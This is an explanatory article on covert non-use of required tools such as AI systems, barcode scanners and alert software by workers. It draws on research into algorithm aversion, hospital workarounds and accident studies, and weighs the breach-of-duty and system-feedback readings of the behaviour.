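# Covert Non-Use of Required AI Tools and What It Shows About System Safety

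## What covert non-use is and what forms it takes

Covert non-use means not using a tool that one's organisation requires, or not using its output, while letting the organisation believe otherwise. The tool may be an AI model, a rule-based warning program, a barcode scanner or military planning software. It counts as a required system if an employer, commander or regulator obliges people to use it for a task. Employers have recently begun to require AI tools, and some staff respond by ignoring the output, feeding the tool sham inputs, or doing the work another way and recording it as done with the tool.

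Covert non-use affects safety because organisations judge automated systems partly by their records of use. Suppose a hospital adopts a program that recommends drug doses. The pharmacists distrust it and quietly work out the doses themselves, but the log attributes every dose to the program. The hospital may then credit the program with the pharmacists' good safety record and employ fewer pharmacists. It is just as much a problem if the program is sound and a pharmacist who skipped it makes a mistake, because investigators will start from a log that wrongly shows the program was used.

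### Where it begins and ends

Covert non-use occurs when a person does not really use a required AI tool, but the organisation thinks they do because of something the person did or kept quiet about. Several kinds of behaviour look similar but meet only one of these two conditions.

Covert non-use is concealed, unlike open refusal. Kjerulff (1992) describes a hospital information system, meant partly to reduce medication errors, that fewer than 15% of the physicians came to use regularly despite several years of intensive effort to win them over. Managers can see non-use on that scale in any count of log-ins and argue with the physicians about it. Covert non-use is also deliberate, so it excludes honest errors. A nurse who accidentally scans the wrong label, or who wrongly thinks she saved an entry, misleads the organisation without meaning to depart from the required procedure.

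An override is a recorded decision to dismiss or go against a system's alert or recommendation. A doctor who reads a drug-interaction warning, dismisses it and types in a reason has used the system as its designers intended. The line between an override and covert non-use is less clear when the doctor types a full stop into the reason box to get past the screen, because the system records the dismissal but not that the warning went unread.

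Covert non-use differs from fraud for gain in its purpose. Someone who falsifies a drug record to steal the drug wants something that doing the job properly would never provide, whereas most covert non-users are still trying to do the job, or at least to keep it. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013) similarly excluded malicious violations and misconduct from the outset in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of 58 studies. They studied workarounds, which are deliberate departures from the prescribed procedure to reach the work's intended goal, and concluded that these can both undermine and protect patient safety. Only 17 of the 58 studies defined the term, which makes it risky to combine findings from this literature.

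Workarounds and covert non-use only partly overlap. A nurse who tells the ward manager that she is skipping a broken scanner is using a workaround openly. An office worker who pads a query count to hide non-use is not using a workaround, because the padding doesn't help get the work done.

### Four forms

| Form | Example | What the organisation's records contain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the output | An insurance assessor opens the system's risk score for each claim, as the rules demand, and decides the claim without reading it. | A viewed score, then a decision |
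| Sham use | An office worker with a quota of chatbot queries sends the same question again and again. | A quota met |
| Doing the task another way and recording it as done by the system | A nurse recognises a patient by sight and scans a spare copy of the patient's barcode at the nurses' station. | A bedside identity check |
| Disabling or evading the system | A lorry driver tapes over the camera that the employer installed to detect drowsiness. | A shift without warnings |

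People combine these forms, and some are easier to detect than others. Repeated queries leave a noticeable pattern, but ignoring the output may leave almost no trace. Suppose an assessor decides yes-or-no claims without ever looking at the system's recommendations, and that the assessor and the system are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. They will agree when both are right (81% of claims) or both are wrong (1%), so a manager who compares the assessor's decisions with the system's recommendations will still find 82% agreement.

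### Why "disuse" is not the same thing

The usual vocabulary for how people treat automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 sorted it into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Operators use automation when they voluntarily switch it on or off. They misuse it when they rely on it too much, for instance by ceasing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people who work alongside it. On this account, abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

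Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the event being detected is. In a hypothetical example, a fault occurs once in 1,000 cases, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off in 5% of sound cases. Over 100,000 cases, it will go off 99 times for a real fault and 4,995 times for nothing, so an operator who answers every alarm will find a fault about once in 51 tries. Dismissing alerts can then become a habit, which researchers call alert fatigue, even though the alarm catches nearly every fault.

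The scheme leaves out whether anybody knows about the disuse. The term describes how much people rely on the automation, so it applies equally to a person who announces their disuse and a person who hides it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) mentions paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. That would be disuse whether the operators switched the controllers off in front of the foreman or did so at night and filled in the log as usual. If they did it openly, the mill's managers would know that they had a dispute or a bad controller, but if they hid it, the managers would think that the controller was working.

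*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each. They judged whether each picture contained a camouflaged soldier before seeing an automated detector's answer. Afterwards, the experimenters offered them 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct answer on ten randomly chosen pictures, and let them base the payment on their own answers or the detector's. Among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own answers. This disuse was open, and the students explained their choices in writing. The result is a reason not to assume that people who reject a system know something about it. However, the students could earn at most $5 in coupons and had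 no prior experience with the task.

A second mismatch is that Dzindolet and colleagues define disuse as failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would help. Ignoring a bad aid is therefore not disuse. Calling every case of covert non-use "disuse" would assume that the system should have been used, which is usually what is in dispute.

### Work as imagined, done and disclosed

Safety research uses a different pair of terms, "work as imagined" and "work as done". Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, defines the first as the assumptions people have about how work should be done, and the second as how somebody actually does it, on one occasion or routinely. He traces the distinction to French ergonomists of the 1950s. He says the two nearly always differ because a procedure presupposes working conditions (enough staff, equipment that works, patients who fit the categories)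 that seldom hold for long. People can easily correct their assumptions about their own work because they notice the mismatch during the day. Correcting them is much harder for someone who wrote the procedure two years ago and works in another building.

Managers have traditionally assumed that the procedure was right and the deviation wrong. In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) attribute this to a view of safety they call Safety-I, in which things go well because people follow the plan and go badly because a component has failed, and people are the least dependable component. Their alternative, Safety-II, starts from the far more frequent cases in which nothing goes wrong. If a process fails once in 10,000 times, hardly anyone investigates the 9,999 successes, which Hollnagel and colleagues attribute to people continually adjusting their work to the conditions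 they meet. They want to combine the two approaches.

This argument about how to look at work gives a reason not to treat every departure from procedure as a defect in the person. But some adjustments, such as a nurse skipping an identity check, can cause harm, and the argument does not establish how many prevent harm and how many cause it.

Shorrock (2020), in *Three spaces for work-as-disclosed*, uses "work-as-disclosed" for what people say or write about work, which can differ from the work itself because of ignorance, the difficulty of explaining technical detail, or fear of the consequences. In covert non-use, the disclosed work matches the imagined work but differs from the work actually done. Hollnagel recommends treating the gap between imagined and actual work as a source of information, but a manager who reads only the records won't see it. The fear Shorrock mentions is also a reason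 to expect the gap to be hardest to see where the penalties for admitting it are highest.

### Hospital staff in 1980

This kind of resistance predates AI. In 1979, Alan Dowling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated a working paper called *Hospital staff interference with medical computer system implementation: an exploratory analysis*. He followed it in 1980 with a journal article, *Do hospital staff interfere with computer system implementation?* According to Anderson and Aydin's *Overview*, a textbook chapter on evaluating health information systems, Dowling's survey covered 40 randomly selected hospitals, and 45% of the information systems failed because of user resistance and staff interference, although they were technically sound.

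Both of Dowling's titles refer to interference, which is weaker than failure because staff can obstruct a system that survives. If each hospital counts once, the 45% figure represents 18 of 40 hospitals, and chance alone could account for a range of roughly 30% to 60% in a sample of that size. Interference seems to have been common in American hospitals by the late 1970s, but a more exact claim would be hard to defend.

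The forms of interference are better documented. Timmons (2003), in *Nurses resisting information technology*, lists five that Dowling distinguished: passive resistance, meaning failure to co-operate; "oral defamation", or speaking badly of the system; alleged inability to operate it; data sabotage; and refusal to use it. Some staff also deliberately broke machines. Only some of this interference is covert. Refusal and complaint are open, while data sabotage and pretended inability work only while they go undetected.

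Timmons then looked for the same five forms in three hospitals in the south of England, where nurses had to write care plans on computer terminals. He interviewed 28 nurses and the three managers in charge of the systems. He found passive resistance and a lot of complaining in every hospital. Refusal was rare, and only one interviewee explicitly took that position. The nurses mostly put off using the system or used it as little as they could, a pattern he calls "resistive compliance". None of the hospitals reached its target of a complete computer care plan for every in-patient. Resistance had not prevented the systems from being introduced, and it continued afterwards in less visible ways.

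He found no data sabotage. There may have been none on those wards, but a nurse who had falsified data would probably not admit it in an interview. The managers thought that alleged inability occurred, but the nurses did not. When someone says "I can't work this thing", it is hard to tell from an interview whether they are pretending.

### What carries over to current AI

Most of the good evidence on covert non-use concerns rule-based alerts, barcode scanners and military software, not the language models that employers now require. The workers' situation carries over best. Like nurses in the 1990s, office workers today are subject to a rule written by someone who does not do the work, their managers can count what is recorded more easily than they can judge the work, and they have a reason to keep quiet.

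How often people dismiss a drug alert depends on how often that alert is wrong, so dismissal rates can't be used to estimate how often a language model is wrong or how often people ignore it. A rule-based alert goes off on a fixed condition, so a reviewer can establish later whether it should have gone off. A language model may answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly, but just as confidently, in another, which makes a worker's distrust harder to confirm or refute. Complaints about language models also go out of date faster. A hospital may keep the same scanner for ten years, whereas a company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times in a single year, so a worker who gave up on the chatbot in the spring may be avoiding a fault that is gone by autumn. Sham use has probably become easier, because a chatbot accepts any text, while a scanner needs at least a barcode.

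### Three readings

People who write about this behaviour explain it in three ways. The first is that it is a breach of duty, because the organisation is responsible for the outcome and has chosen a procedure, and an employee who fakes compliance corrupts a record that others depend on. The second is that it provides information about a faulty system. *Resistance to technology* (1980), a conference paper on health care from the same year as Dowling's article, already proposed using users' resistance to learn how to improve the system. The third is that it is a conflict over who controls the work. Markus (1980), in *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation*, gave a political account of how organisations introduce information systems, and Timmons concluded that the nurses he studied were resisting the ways of working built into the software as much as the software itself.

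A single act can fit all three. The nurse with the spare barcode has broken a rule, may be coping with a scanner that cannot read a wet wristband, and may also resent a device that times her rounds. The facts of the case determine which explanation should guide the organisation's response.

One question is whether people who bypass a system are right about it. If they mostly resemble the students who bet against a better detector, there is a strong case for insisting on the rule, but if they are mostly right, enforcing it adds to the danger. Another question is whether their behaviour identifies faults. Staff may be right that a system is poor, but their avoidance may not show an engineer where the faults are. Avoidance is more useful when it clusters around one screen or one type of patient. If it follows loss of autonomy instead, wherever the errors are, that would support the explanation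 that people avoid the system to keep control. A third question is whether an organisation can detect covert non-use and respond to it without driving it further out of sight, since penalties give people a reason to hide it better.

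## The case for treating it as a breach of duty

Managers who treat covert non-use as a breach of duty argue that the organisation is responsible for the outcome and so has the right to choose the procedure. Under English law, for example, every employment contract includes an implied duty to obey lawful and reasonable instructions. An employee who thinks the procedure is bad can say so, but secretly departing from it takes the decision away from the people who will have to answer for the outcome.

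Decision researchers have been collecting evidence since the 1950s that required systems are often better than the people who have to use them. This argument would be weak if the systems were mostly worse.

### People reject systems that outperform them

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict, for example, whether they would violate parole. The clinical method relies on an expert's judgment of the facts, and the mechanical method combines them with a formula. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They substantially outperformed the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts substantially outperformed the formulas far less often.

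The formula therefore had no substantial advantage in more than half the studies. A manager can reply that a formula that only matches an expert is still cheaper and always gives the same answer to the same facts. A harder problem is that a worker may know facts the formula never receives. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 American workers about the AI and rule-based systems they used. Two bankers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a medical-insurance problem. The automated underwriting system did not seem to account for those circumstances, and the bankers had few ways to enter them.

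People often choose not to use formulas even when the formulas forecast better. To find out why, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015) ran five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the main task, participants played a business-school admissions officer and forecast how real students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw how the model, they themselves, or both did on 15 practice cases, while others skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus paid $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the student's actual rank.

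The model was the better choice in every experiment. People's forecasts were off by 15% to 29% more than the model's in the student task, and by 90% to 97% more in a task that involved ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform chose it less often than those who had not. Participants who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them had seen it beat the human. Seeing the human's larger mistakes did not put participants off the human as much. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion.

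Participants in the student task had some reason to be disappointed. The experimenters had described the model as sophisticated, but it missed by about 23 percentiles on average. Answering "50th percentile" every time would miss by about 25 if the students were spread evenly. Participants missed by 27 or more, so they would have done better with the constant guess. This reason for disappointment does not apply to the airline task, where the model was off by about 4 places out of 50 and people by about 8. Seeing the model perform still made people less likely to choose it. The stakes were low throughout, and in the first experiment betting on the model was worth 40 cents more on average.

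Other researchers have found the opposite preference. In six experiments in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people relied more on advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The introduction to *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* lists some studies that found aversion, some that found appreciation and others that found no difference. But Logg and colleagues also found that people give too little weight to advice in general, which is a problem for an employer whatever the cause. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a similar tendency, "automation neglect", in experiments where the AI was often more accurate than the people it advised.

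Expertise doesn't seem to stop clinicians from rejecting correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists who examined images for a precancerous condition of the gullet disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases, and the experienced ones were more reluctant to follow the AI. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a test on stored images, clinicians first disagreed with the AI's diagnosis in 499 assessments. Their final diagnosis was right 96% of the time when they then accepted its advice and 32% of the time when they rejected it. But they were more likely to reject the advice when it was wrong. A correct diagnosis after a rejection means that the AI was wrong, so it was wrong in at least 32% of the cases where clinicians rejected its advice, compared with 4% of those where they accepted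 it.

Another reason to insist on use is that people who choose when to use a system get a distorted picture of how good it is. Jiankun Sun describes such a case in Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*. Salespeople at an online education company had an AI tool that matched teachers with prospective customers. They mostly used it for customers who were unlikely to buy, and kept their own methods for the promising ones. Suppose that 30% of promising customers and 5% of the others buy, whether the tool or a salesperson does the matching. The tool will then appear to succeed about 5% of the time and the salespeople about 30%, although they are equally good at matching.

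Sun and colleagues had the company force some staff to use the tool for all customers during a trial period. Afterwards these staff used it almost 16% more than a control group, and the difference did not fade. Professor Cao, a co-author, told the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school that the team had originally wanted only a fair evaluation of the tool. A salesperson who secretly skipped the tool would have spoiled that evaluation, including any chance of showing that the tool was bad. The gain in sales is less clear, because Sun says only that the tool performed comparably to manual selection, or possibly better.

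### Bypassing a safeguard goes with harm

Safety officers worry more about skipped checks than about forecasts. The best data on skipped checks come from hospital barcode scanners, which are rule-based and do no forecasting. A nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and a program alerts the nurse if they do not match the prescription. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 patients in Dutch hospitals. Observers accompanied nurses on their rounds between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being watched but not exactly what the observers were recording.

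Workarounds occurred in 66% of the administrations, and errors were more common in those administrations (adjusted odds ratio 3.06, 95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). If one in ten administrations without a workaround contained an error, this ratio would mean that about one in four with a workaround did. The most common workaround was not scanning at all (36%). In another 28%, the nurse did not scan the patient because the patient had no wristband, and 11% involved scanning the drugs wrongly, scanning several at once or ignoring alerts.

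Workarounds are associated with errors, but the same pressures may cause both. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), a second article from the same project, supports this explanation. It reports workarounds in a slightly lower share of administrations, 62.7%. The odds of a workaround were 5.61 times as high on shifts with six or more patients per nurse as on shifts with five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high in the evening as in the early morning. A nurse with too many patients will probably skip scans and also make more mistakes, and statistical adjustment can account only for pressures that researchers recorded.

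The kinds of error also support this view. Omissions, where a patient did not get a drug that was due, made up 78% of them. A scan can stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug, but it is less clear how skipping one would make her forget a dose. The forgotten dose and the missing scan may be the same lapse. Drugs that no doctor had ordered made up 8% of the errors and wrong doses 6%, and these are the errors a scanner is most likely to catch. The observers had instructions to step in if they saw a potentially dangerous error, and they never had to.

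A safety officer can accept much of this and still want the scan. Van der Veen and colleagues cite several studies in which medication errors fell substantially after hospitals introduced scanners, which is better evidence that scanning itself helps. And if overloaded nurses make more mistakes, they most need a check. But the Dutch data can't support the claim that enforcing the scan would remove two-thirds of the errors, even though a causal reading of the odds ratio might suggest it.

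### Other people's work depends on it

A nurse who skips a scan mainly endangers one patient. But some required systems coordinate many people, so one person's departure from the system can affect the others. In the interviews by Lee and colleagues, a supply chain analyst complained about coworkers who ignore the system's plan and do their own thing, because "it breaks everything for everyone else."

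Suppose a system sets a delivery to a shop at 500 units. The planner thinks this is too many, sends 300 and records 500. The system then schedules the next delivery as if the shop had 200 more units than it does, and the shop's staff find out when the shelf is empty. If the planner had recorded 300, the system could have adjusted. Even if 300 was the right number, the false entry causes the shortage, which is why managers who think this way object to concealment more than to disagreement.

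The evidence is thin, since it rests on one analyst's complaint, and Lee and colleagues did not measure any disruption. The argument also applies only where work is interdependent, and an office worker who writes an email without the company chatbot disrupts nobody. The interviews also suggest why people might prefer not to tell others when they depart from the AI's recommendation. A recruiting director said that staff who disagree with it have to explain themselves to the team, while those who follow it do not.

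### Small departures become routine

The most alarming part of the managers' case comes from two accident studies that predate current AI. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The design did not allow for damage to the rings, but engineers had found erosion on one as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each safe return made further erosion look more ordinary. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a departure from its own standard because nothing bad has followed.

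This could easily happen with a required check. Suppose skipping the check causes harm once in 2,000 times. A nurse who skips it five times a day would go 400 working days, on average, before causing harm, and would reasonably feel that the check is pointless. A hospital with 200 such nurses would harm a patient about every other day. If the nurses also recorded the checks as done, nobody would connect the harm with the skipping.

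Scott Snook, a US Army officer, studied a case in which several groups had departed from procedure at once. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The written rules required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before anyone else entered, but helicopter crews had become used to going in first. The helicopters were transmitting an identification code meant for flights outside the zone and using a different radio frequency from the fighters. Controllers in a radar aircraft had tracked the helicopters but did not warn the fighter pilots, who mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

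In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook called the underlying process practical drift, in which local practice slowly moves away from written procedure. Each group adapts the rules to its own work, which is usually harmless because the groups seldom depend closely on one another. When they suddenly depend on one another, each expects the others to be following the original rules. The fighter pilots did not expect friendly aircraft to be in the zone before they arrived.

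A simple calculation shows how much such expectations can matter. If three people independently check something and each misses one fault in 100, all three will miss one in a million. If each secretly skips half the checks, trusting the other two, all three will miss about one in eight.

These studies are an imperfect match for covert non-use, because the O-ring engineers documented the erosion and took it through NASA's formal reviews, and the helicopter crews were not hiding their habits. A manager might argue that hidden departures are even worse, since these visible ones went uncorrected. But Vaughan and Snook chose their cases because they ended in disaster, so we cannot learn from these cases how often drift ends harmlessly or even improves a procedure. Both also described competent people doing what had become normal around them, rather than blaming bad individuals, which makes their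 work hard to use as a justification for punishment.

### How employers enforce AI use

Employers who require AI tools have tended to enforce the duty by measuring use. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that firms increasingly track how much staff use AI, include it in performance evaluations and sometimes set a minimum, such as the 200 queries a month that one medical-device company demanded. Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in an April 2025 memo that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had dismissed engineers who had no good reason for not having tried the company's AI coding tools.

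Workers have responded partly by making a show of enthusiasm. Gong and colleagues mention "tokenmaxxing", the technology sector's term for running up AI use to score well on usage counts (tokens are the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure use). *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, November 2026) reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them, even when it slowed them down. *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) describes a survey in which some employees admitted to tampering with performance reviews to make AI appear less effective. Such tampering is closer to sabotage than to covert non-use, and it fits the breach-of-duty reading well. But one of the two firms behind the survey, Writer, sells AI agents to businesses and has an interest in blaming failed rollouts on staff.

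Staff may also be getting contradictory instructions. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. Without judging the quality of the work, they trusted the report 68% of the time when the employee had not used AI and 24% of the time when the employee had. Tangermann also mentions a chief executive who threatened to fire the next person who sent unedited chatbot text. Employees who must use AI to raise their usage count, but must not appear to have used it, have a reason to hide both use and non-use. Some employers are now reconsidering because of cost. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported in July that incentives were changing as the bills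 arrived.

The arguments for a duty give little support to usage targets. The forecasting studies support consulting a system where it is more accurate than the person. The scanner studies support keeping a particular check in place, and the supply chain example supports honest records. None of them supports a minimum number of queries, which an employee can meet without using any of the answers. The sales experiment comes closest, but the employer in that case required the tool for a defined task during a trial and then examined the results.

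### Why conscientious staff deviate so often

Anyone who regards covert non-use as a breach of duty has to explain why so many dutiful people depart from required procedures. The 272 Dutch nurses had all agreed to let an observer follow them, and they still used workarounds in about two-thirds of administrations. A few careless nurses could not account for that rate. Van der Veen and colleagues found that workarounds were strongly linked to the number of patients per nurse, but not significantly to the nurses' work experience. Even a conscientious nurse can't scan a wristband if the patient doesn't have one.

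Managers can answer that the departure has become normal on the ward, so new nurses learn it from good colleagues. This is plausible, but it makes the managers responsible too, because they allowed it to become normal. They also share responsibility if the explanation is that nurses have too many patients. Nurses may still have breached their duty in either case. A lorry driver who speeds to meet an impossible timetable is still speeding, although a fine will do little to stop the next driver with the same timetable from speeding too. Many safety specialists therefore favour a just culture, which reserves punishment for reckless or malicious acts.

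Closer supervision may not be enough either. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that when someone comes to check, staff follow the scheduling system for a while, then go back to doing what they want because they don't really like it. The same crew member had noticed that one colleague was always assigned to the same station, and could only guess at how the system assigned stations.

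## The case for treating it as information about the system

If a nurse can't scan a patient who has no wristband, safety scientists would ask why patients lose their wristbands, since the answer might help and repeating the scanning rule won't. Human-factors researchers, who study how equipment and working conditions affect what people do, argue more generally that people mostly bypass a system because it gets in the way of their work, so a bypass shows where the design doesn't fit the job. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, similarly describes violations as usually well-meaning and common where equipment and tasks are badly designed.

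### Errors and violations

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the psychologist James Reason (2008) distinguishes violations from errors. People make errors when they do something they didn't intend or follow a plan that turns out to be wrong, whereas they commit violations when they break a rule on purpose, usually without intending harm. Reason became interested in violations after the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986, when operators deliberately disabled safety systems to finish an electrical test. The test plan included disconnecting the emergency cooling system.

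Reason thinks that the people who write rules provoke many violations. After an accident they tend to ban whatever action contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks over the years, while what workers need to do to finish the job may not. Eventually some jobs can't be done without breaking the rules. British Rail, for example, prohibited shunters from standing between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. But some couplings were too short to connect unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only when the wagons met. To join those wagons, a shunter had to stand in the gap, and some shunters died there each year. An inspector who asked how the job was done, instead of only disciplining the shunter for breaking the rule, would have found that the coupling was too short.

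Reason calls these necessary violations and distinguishes them from cutting corners to save effort or breaking rules for excitement. He describes the most likely offenders as young men with a high opinion of their own skills, whose violations may reveal little about the system. Necessary violations can also become habits once people discover that the forbidden way is easier, and then continue after the fault that caused them is gone.

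Obeying a rule can be dangerous too. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure required staff to gather in the accommodation area, which was in the path of a later fireball. Most of those who went there died. Some divers ignored the procedure, climbed down to the bottom of the platform and reached a rescue boat. Their choice looks right in hindsight, but a manager has to decide whether to enforce a rule before knowing how events will turn out.

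Reason also reports a study in which Verschuur, Hudson and Parker tested two explanations for rule-breaking on 182 workers on a North Sea platform. One explanation used four factors: whether workers expected to break rules, whether they saw a better way of working, how skilled they felt, and how well the job was planned. These accounted for 64% of the variation in rule-breaking. The other explanation, based on supervision and punishment, accounted for 20%, and adding it to the four factors raised the total only to 67%. Reason concludes that more detection and punishment would bring marginal improvements. However, expecting to break a rule would predict breaking it whatever the cause, so the 64% is weaker support for blaming the workplace than it seems.

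### Barcode scanners in five hospitals

The most detailed evidence for this view also concerns hospital barcode scanners. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006: a university hospital in the Midwest and four hospitals in one East Coast group. They combined five methods:

- They watched and shadowed nurses at two hospitals.
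- They interviewed nurses, pharmacists and managers.
- They sat in on staff meetings about the scanners.
- One hospital's staff, with some of the researchers, listed the ways in which giving drugs could fail. They found 202, of which 92 involved the scanners.
- They analysed a month of override logs from the four East Coast hospitals, covering more than 300,000 drug administrations.

Using both the log and observers was useful because a nurse might type in a reason that an observer could not have guessed, and an observer might see a trick that the log recorded as a normal scan.

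Koppel and colleagues identified 15 types of workaround. Seven omit a step, seven change a step or add an unauthorised one, and one puts the steps in the wrong order. They also listed 31 probable causes, of which 12 were organisational and 11 technological. The rest had to do with the task, the patient or the building. In one example, a sticker reminding nurses to scan a drug's barcode covered the barcode. The table lists four of the workarounds and the errors they thought each could cause.

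| Obstacle | Workaround | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| The computer cart does not fit into the patient's room | The nurse leaves it in the corridor and takes only the scanner in | She does not see the warning that this is the wrong patient |
| Audible alarms disturb patients | Staff mute them | Nobody hears a warning about the wrong drug or patient |
| A dose consists of several separately packed tablets | The nurse scans one packet several times | One of the other packets contains a different drug or strength |
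| The program asks for confirmation as soon as the nurse has scanned the drug, but preparing it takes time | She records the drug as given before giving it | The patient never takes it |

Nurses overrode the scanner for 10.3% of the medications they charted. They overrode it for the patient on 4.2% of the 142,203 occasions when they gave a patient one or more drugs. At that rate, a patient who received drugs four times a day would have an override about every six days.

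The reasons nurses recorded mostly suggest that something prevented them from scanning. Of the 6,035 patient overrides, 3,631 involved a missing or unreadable wristband, and 1,334 involved flat batteries or other equipment trouble. The medication overrides are less helpful. In 24,620 of 31,772, the nurse reported only that the barcode would not scan, so an engineer can't tell whether to replace the label or the scanner. That reason would also be convenient for a nurse who had not tried to scan. Nurses reported that scanning was unnecessary in only four overrides all month, but few would write that in a record their managers can read.

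Some of the findings led one hospital group to replace the batteries in all its machines and the manufacturers to change their hardware and software. But newer studies still report the same kinds of obstacle. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a 2024 study of children's wards, found that staff had to print new wristbands when patients arrived on the ward, that the printers often failed, and that spilt liquid medicines made the barcodes on bottles unreadable. A 2025 review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, also lists a shortage of working barcodes and inflexible software among the barriers to scanning.

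### From a soaked wristband to the wrong patient

Copying a patient's barcode shows how an obstacle can lead to an error without leaving a trace. Koppel and colleagues found wristbands that were chewed, soaked, cut or missing. Nurses also disliked waking a sleeping patient to reach a wristband under the blankets. A nurse could override the scan, but she would have to explain it every time. A spare barcode taped to the doorjamb scans at the first attempt and doesn't wake the patient.

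At the next drug round, she scans the drug and then the copy on the doorjamb. The program checks whether the drug matches a prescription for the person whose number is on the copy. It does, so no alert appears, and the log records that she identified the patient. This causes no trouble while the right person is in the bed. But if that patient moves to another room overnight and the copy stays on the doorjamb, the new patient can receive the old patient's drug, again without an alert, because the program compares barcodes and has no information about who is in the bed.

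*Wrong-Patient Medication Errors* (Yang and Grissinger, 2013) points out that this kind of mistake is two errors, since one patient gets a drug that nobody ordered for them and another misses a dose. The paper analyses 813 wrong-patient reports from Pennsylvania over six months in 2011. In 286 of them, the mistake occurred while a nurse was giving the drug, and 35 of those involved confusion between roommates or similar room numbers. A copied barcode removes the check that should catch such confusion. The people who filed the 813 reports classed only four as harmful. It is unknown how many of the errors involved copied barcodes.

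The practice also occurred outside the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied. Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) reports that nurses in some hospitals kept spare wristbands on a ring or attached them to the bedside. Drug Topics' *Bar-code shortcuts lead to gaps in patient safety* describes a ward where three night nurses had called in sick. The remaining nurses made substitute barcodes for all the patients and scanned them before entering the rooms, so the recorded times were also wrong. The cause on that ward was a staff shortage, which a better scanner would not have solved.

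Copied barcodes are also missing from the 4.2%, because the log records them as successful scans. A nurse who overrides the scanner for every soaked wristband will therefore look less compliant than a colleague who scans copies. If managers set a target for reducing overrides, they will give the honest nurse a reason to start making copies too.

### How people choose a workaround

In *Theory of Workarounds*, Alter (2014) tried to give a general explanation of such choices, using about 300 articles about hospitals, factories, offices and public agencies. In his account, a person first sees a need for a workaround because something stands between them and a goal. They think of the workarounds their knowledge allows and weigh the effort, benefits and risks of each, including the risk that a monitoring system will reveal what they did. They may also weigh ethical doubts. They then choose a workaround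 or decide against one, and the consequences may affect people elsewhere who depend on the same records.

Tighter monitoring can therefore change which workaround people choose without removing their reason for wanting one. Alter gives an example from Alojairi (2010), in which a quality-control group demanded project plans from other departments before those departments had the necessary facts. People sometimes filled in the forms with invalid data to gain time. In another example, social workers at a children's agency had to meet production targets but wanted to look after their clients properly, so they logged some cases as complete while holding them for further review. Managers reading the log would have thought the targets were realistic.

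Alter traces workarounds to obstacles in the work and to conflicts between people's goals. Workarounds that come from conflicting goals can also be informative, as with the social workers, but they may reveal more about a target or an incentive than about the software. His definition of a workaround covers personal as well as organisational goals, so it includes pretending to comply and even cheating for gain. He explicitly declines to assume that workarounds are benevolent.

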